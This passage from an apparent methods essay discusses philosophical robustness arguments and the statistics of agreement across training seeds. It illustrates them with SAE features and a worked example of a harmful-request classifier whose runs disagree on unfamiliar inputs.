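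In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that each model combines a common core $C$ with a variable part $V_i$. If $C$ and $V_i$ together imply a result $R$ for every $i$, and the variable parts cover all the alternatives, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Here the core is the training recipe and the variable part is the seed. Agreement across many seeds therefore suggests that the recipe leads to the result, but not that the recipe is right. Levins himself says that strong support for the conclusion also requires confidence in the core.

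In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) questions whether Schupbach's account extends from experiments to models. In one of her examples, a detective knows that either everyone in a room saw a murder or nobody did, and that they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once one person has answered, the detective learns nothing by asking the others. Similarly, training deception probes from more seeds adds no evidence if they use regularised logistic regression, because every seed provably leads to the same probe.

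Harris also points out that a fact about the world can explain why models agree only if the models can detect it. If ten classifiers label a request harmful, for example, its harmfulness explains their agreement only if training has taught them to recognise harm.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that scientists can't use robustness arguments to decide what to believe when methods disagree, which he thinks they usually do. For example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models suggested that it also travels through the air. In reply, *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) argues that robustness remains a useful guide to research when evidence conflicts. Houkes and colleagues likewise note that failing to reproduce a result can help researchers find the assumption that the result depends on. Eisenstein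 and colleagues learned something similar by varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately.

### What one more seed is worth

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature in a single run. She thinks the probability is 0.3 that the feature is real (it reflects structure in the network), 0.4 that it is an accident of the seed, and 0.3 that it is an artefact of the shared data or method. A real feature or an artefact would reappear in a new run with probability 0.95, and an accident with probability 0.05.

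The feature returns in one new run. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is real becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.285}{0.59} \approx 0.48.$$

If it returns in all of $n$ new runs, and the runs are independent given each explanation, the probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95^n}{0.6 \times 0.95^n + 0.4 \times 0.05^n}.$$

The probability that the feature is real always stays below 0.50, because a real feature and an artefact predict the new runs equally well and so remain equally probable. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the data or the method. Suppose a real feature would survive such a change with probability 0.9, an artefact with probability 0.2 and an accident with probability 0.05.

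| Evidence | Real feature | Accident of the seed | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new run | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Returns under one new seed | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Returns under two new seeds | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.499 |
| Returns under one new seed, then with new data and method | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.18 |

The 0.50 limit depends on the starting probabilities. If the researcher had started with a probability of 0.5 for a real feature and 0.1 for an artefact, agreement between seeds could have raised the probability of a real feature to about 0.83. Agreement between seeds is most convincing when we already have good reason to think an artefact is unlikely.

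She could also change the seed, data and method all at once. If the feature returned, the probability that it is real would rise from 0.30 to 0.77. But if it didn't return, the probability would be 0.58 for an accident and 0.37 for an artefact. Changing only the seed first makes a failure easier to interpret, because if the feature doesn't return, the probability of an accident rises to 0.93.

That last figure assumes that training almost always finds real features. It may not, because an SAE with too few features can learn different ones in each run, as Song and colleagues showed with artificial data. If a real feature returned only 60% of the time, one failure to return would lower the probability that the feature is real only from 0.30 to 0.23.

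### How many runs are enough

If a result fails to return in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that it returns in all of $N$ new runs is $(1 - q)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If $N$ runs show no disagreement, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about $3/N$, at 95% confidence. The approximation gives 30% for ten runs (the exact figure is 26%) and 6% for fifty. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs 29 runs if the failure rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

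$N$ is the number of independent runs, not pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs but are still only ten pieces of evidence. Runs that share a pretrained network count as one run when the question is about pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models of each size came from five pretraining runs, so even perfect agreement among them would have been compatible with a different result in up to 45% of pretraining runs.

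Estimating a rate takes more runs than detecting disagreement. If a feature returns in 75% of runs, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 14 percentage points, while one from 95 runs has a standard error of 4. For normally distributed scores, ten runs put the true standard deviation between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured one. Ten runs may therefore be enough to compare two training recipes only if they differ greatly.

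### An order for the checks

Most of these checks rule out an explanation that would make later results harder to interpret. Those that need little or no new training mostly come first.

Before interpreting a disagreement, researchers should remove differences between equivalent solutions. For example, they should match SAE features regardless of order and ignore any constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. If the disagreement then disappears, it was only a difference in notation. Otherwise, it could still come from noise, underdetermination or an ill-posed concept. Deciding beforehand which differences don't matter helps, because a flexible enough matching method can make unrelated solutions look similar.

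**Measuring the noise** can mean splitting the test set, as Jordan did, or splitting repeated answers to each prompt, as Chang and colleagues did. Noise becomes a more likely explanation if the gap between runs shrinks towards zero as the measurements improve. If a gap remains after correcting for noise, the runs really do differ. Longer training can then show whether they differ only because training stopped too early, as Lim and colleagues found for some features.

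Where runs disagree helps identify the cause. Underdetermination is more likely if runs agree on familiar inputs but diverge on unfamiliar ones, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. Unstable training is more likely if a few runs do badly on everything, as with BERT-Large. Repeating one stage of training at a time shows which stage the difference comes from. An ill-posed concept is more likely if people also disagree about the disputed items, which researchers have to ask them to find out.

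**Models that differ in detail may still agree at a coarser level.** Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features spanned similar subspaces, and attention heads with the same function can appear in different layers. Such agreement supports a claim about the subspace or the function only if it exceeds what chance would produce, and the individual directions or positions remain underdetermined.

**Researchers can run a control with no structure to find**, such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights or a classifier trained on shuffled labels. If runs agree just as well on the control, their agreement is weaker evidence of real structure and may be an artefact of the method. Explanation scores failed this test in Heap and colleagues' experiments, while the share of stable features passed it in Gerasimov and colleagues'. A measure that passes could still reflect a quirk of the real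 data that the control lacks.

**Varying the data, the method and the definition one at a time** can help explain why runs agree or disagree. If the runs agree more when the data are more varied, that supports underdetermination as the reason they disagreed. If the runs agree on each dataset but the answer changes from one dataset to the next, the earlier agreement probably reflected the data. A change of method is harder to interpret because two methods may solve different problems, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues' estimators did.

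One way to test whether a concept is ill-posed is to change its definition and see whether the answer changes. In ecology, "niche breadth" describes how wide a range of conditions a species uses. Levins found two formulas for it that met his requirements, and applied both to fruit flies in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species from the *tripunctata* group by one formula (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one by the other (10.5 against 12.0). Catching more flies would not show which formula is right. Levins contrasts this with competing proposals for the structure of haemoglobin, where scientists can find out which is true. He recommends reporting both measures of niche breadth until there is a reason to prefer one.

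### A harmful-request classifier with ten seeds

Suppose a company wants to block harmful requests to its chatbot. It fine-tunes a pretrained language model ten times, changing only the seed, and tests the resulting classifiers on 2,000 familiar requests and 2,000 from a new source. Half of the requests in each set are harmful. On familiar requests, the average error is 5%, and two runs disagree on 5% of items. On new requests, they disagree on 22%.

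The company first adjusts each run's cut-off so that all ten block the same share of familiar requests. Otherwise, two runs that rank every request identically could appear to disagree. The 5% and 22% figures are the disagreement that remains after this adjustment.

The next step is to check whether the differences could be noise. With 2,000 requests in each set, the margin of error for a pair of runs is about one percentage point on familiar requests and two on new ones, so the gap between 5% and 22% disagreement is far too large to be chance. On familiar requests, the disagreement rate matches the error rate, as it did for Jordan's classifiers. If the ten accuracy scores have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, as his formula predicts, the differences between them are noise and the company has no reason to prefer any one run.

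The larger problem is therefore in the new requests. Disagreement on a request is highest when five runs block it and five allow it, which puts 25 of the 45 pairs of runs in conflict. For the average disagreement to reach 22%, the runs must split on at least 40% of the new requests. Each run still blocks between 47% and 51% of them, so the company can predict how many requests it will block, but not which ones.

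As a control, the company trains several runs on shuffled labels. These runs disagree with each other on 48% of the new requests, close to the 50% expected if each run blocked half of them at random. The much higher agreement among the original runs therefore comes from the labels, not just from the shared pretrained model.

The company then draws 200 of the disputed new requests at random and asks three people to label each one. The three disagree on 120 of the requests and agree on 80.

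The best explanation for the models' disagreement on the 80 requests where people agree is that the training data didn't determine how to label them. Some might be plainly harmful requests written as poems, which the training data never included. The remedy is to add labelled examples of these kinds and train ten new runs. The new runs should then disagree less on new requests of the same kind. If they don't, the company should try another method or pretrained model.

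The other 120 requests may show that the concept is ill-posed. Some might ask how to pick a lock, which one person considers dangerous and another considers a hobby. If so, someone should decide which requests the company wants to block and write that into the guidelines. Before that, the company should ask the same people to label the requests again, because careless labeling can also cause disagreement.

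The 120 splits and 80 agreements are only a rough guide to how many requests are contested. If each person mislabels a clear request 5% of the time, three people will split on about 14% of clear requests. Three people will also agree by chance on a quarter of the requests that divide the public evenly. If every contested request divided the public evenly, then at these rates about 151 of the 200 would be contested, including nearly half of the 80 on which the three agreed. If people divided less evenly, the number would be higher. The company should ask more people about the 80 before treating them as clear.

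The company also needs to check requests on which all ten runs agree. Suppose people split on 60 out of 200 of these, or 30%, compared with 60% of the disputed ones. Disagreement between runs is then a useful but incomplete warning sign. If the runs disagree on half of the 2,000 new requests, people would split on about 600 of those 1,000 and about 300 of the other 1,000. If the company looked only at disputed requests, it would miss a third of the requests that split people.

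Both problems can affect a single request, such as a poem asking how to pick a lock. The runs may disagree because the wording is unfamiliar, and people may disagree because the policy is unclear. The company should settle the policy before it collects more examples. Otherwise, the new labels would reflect the same disagreement among people.
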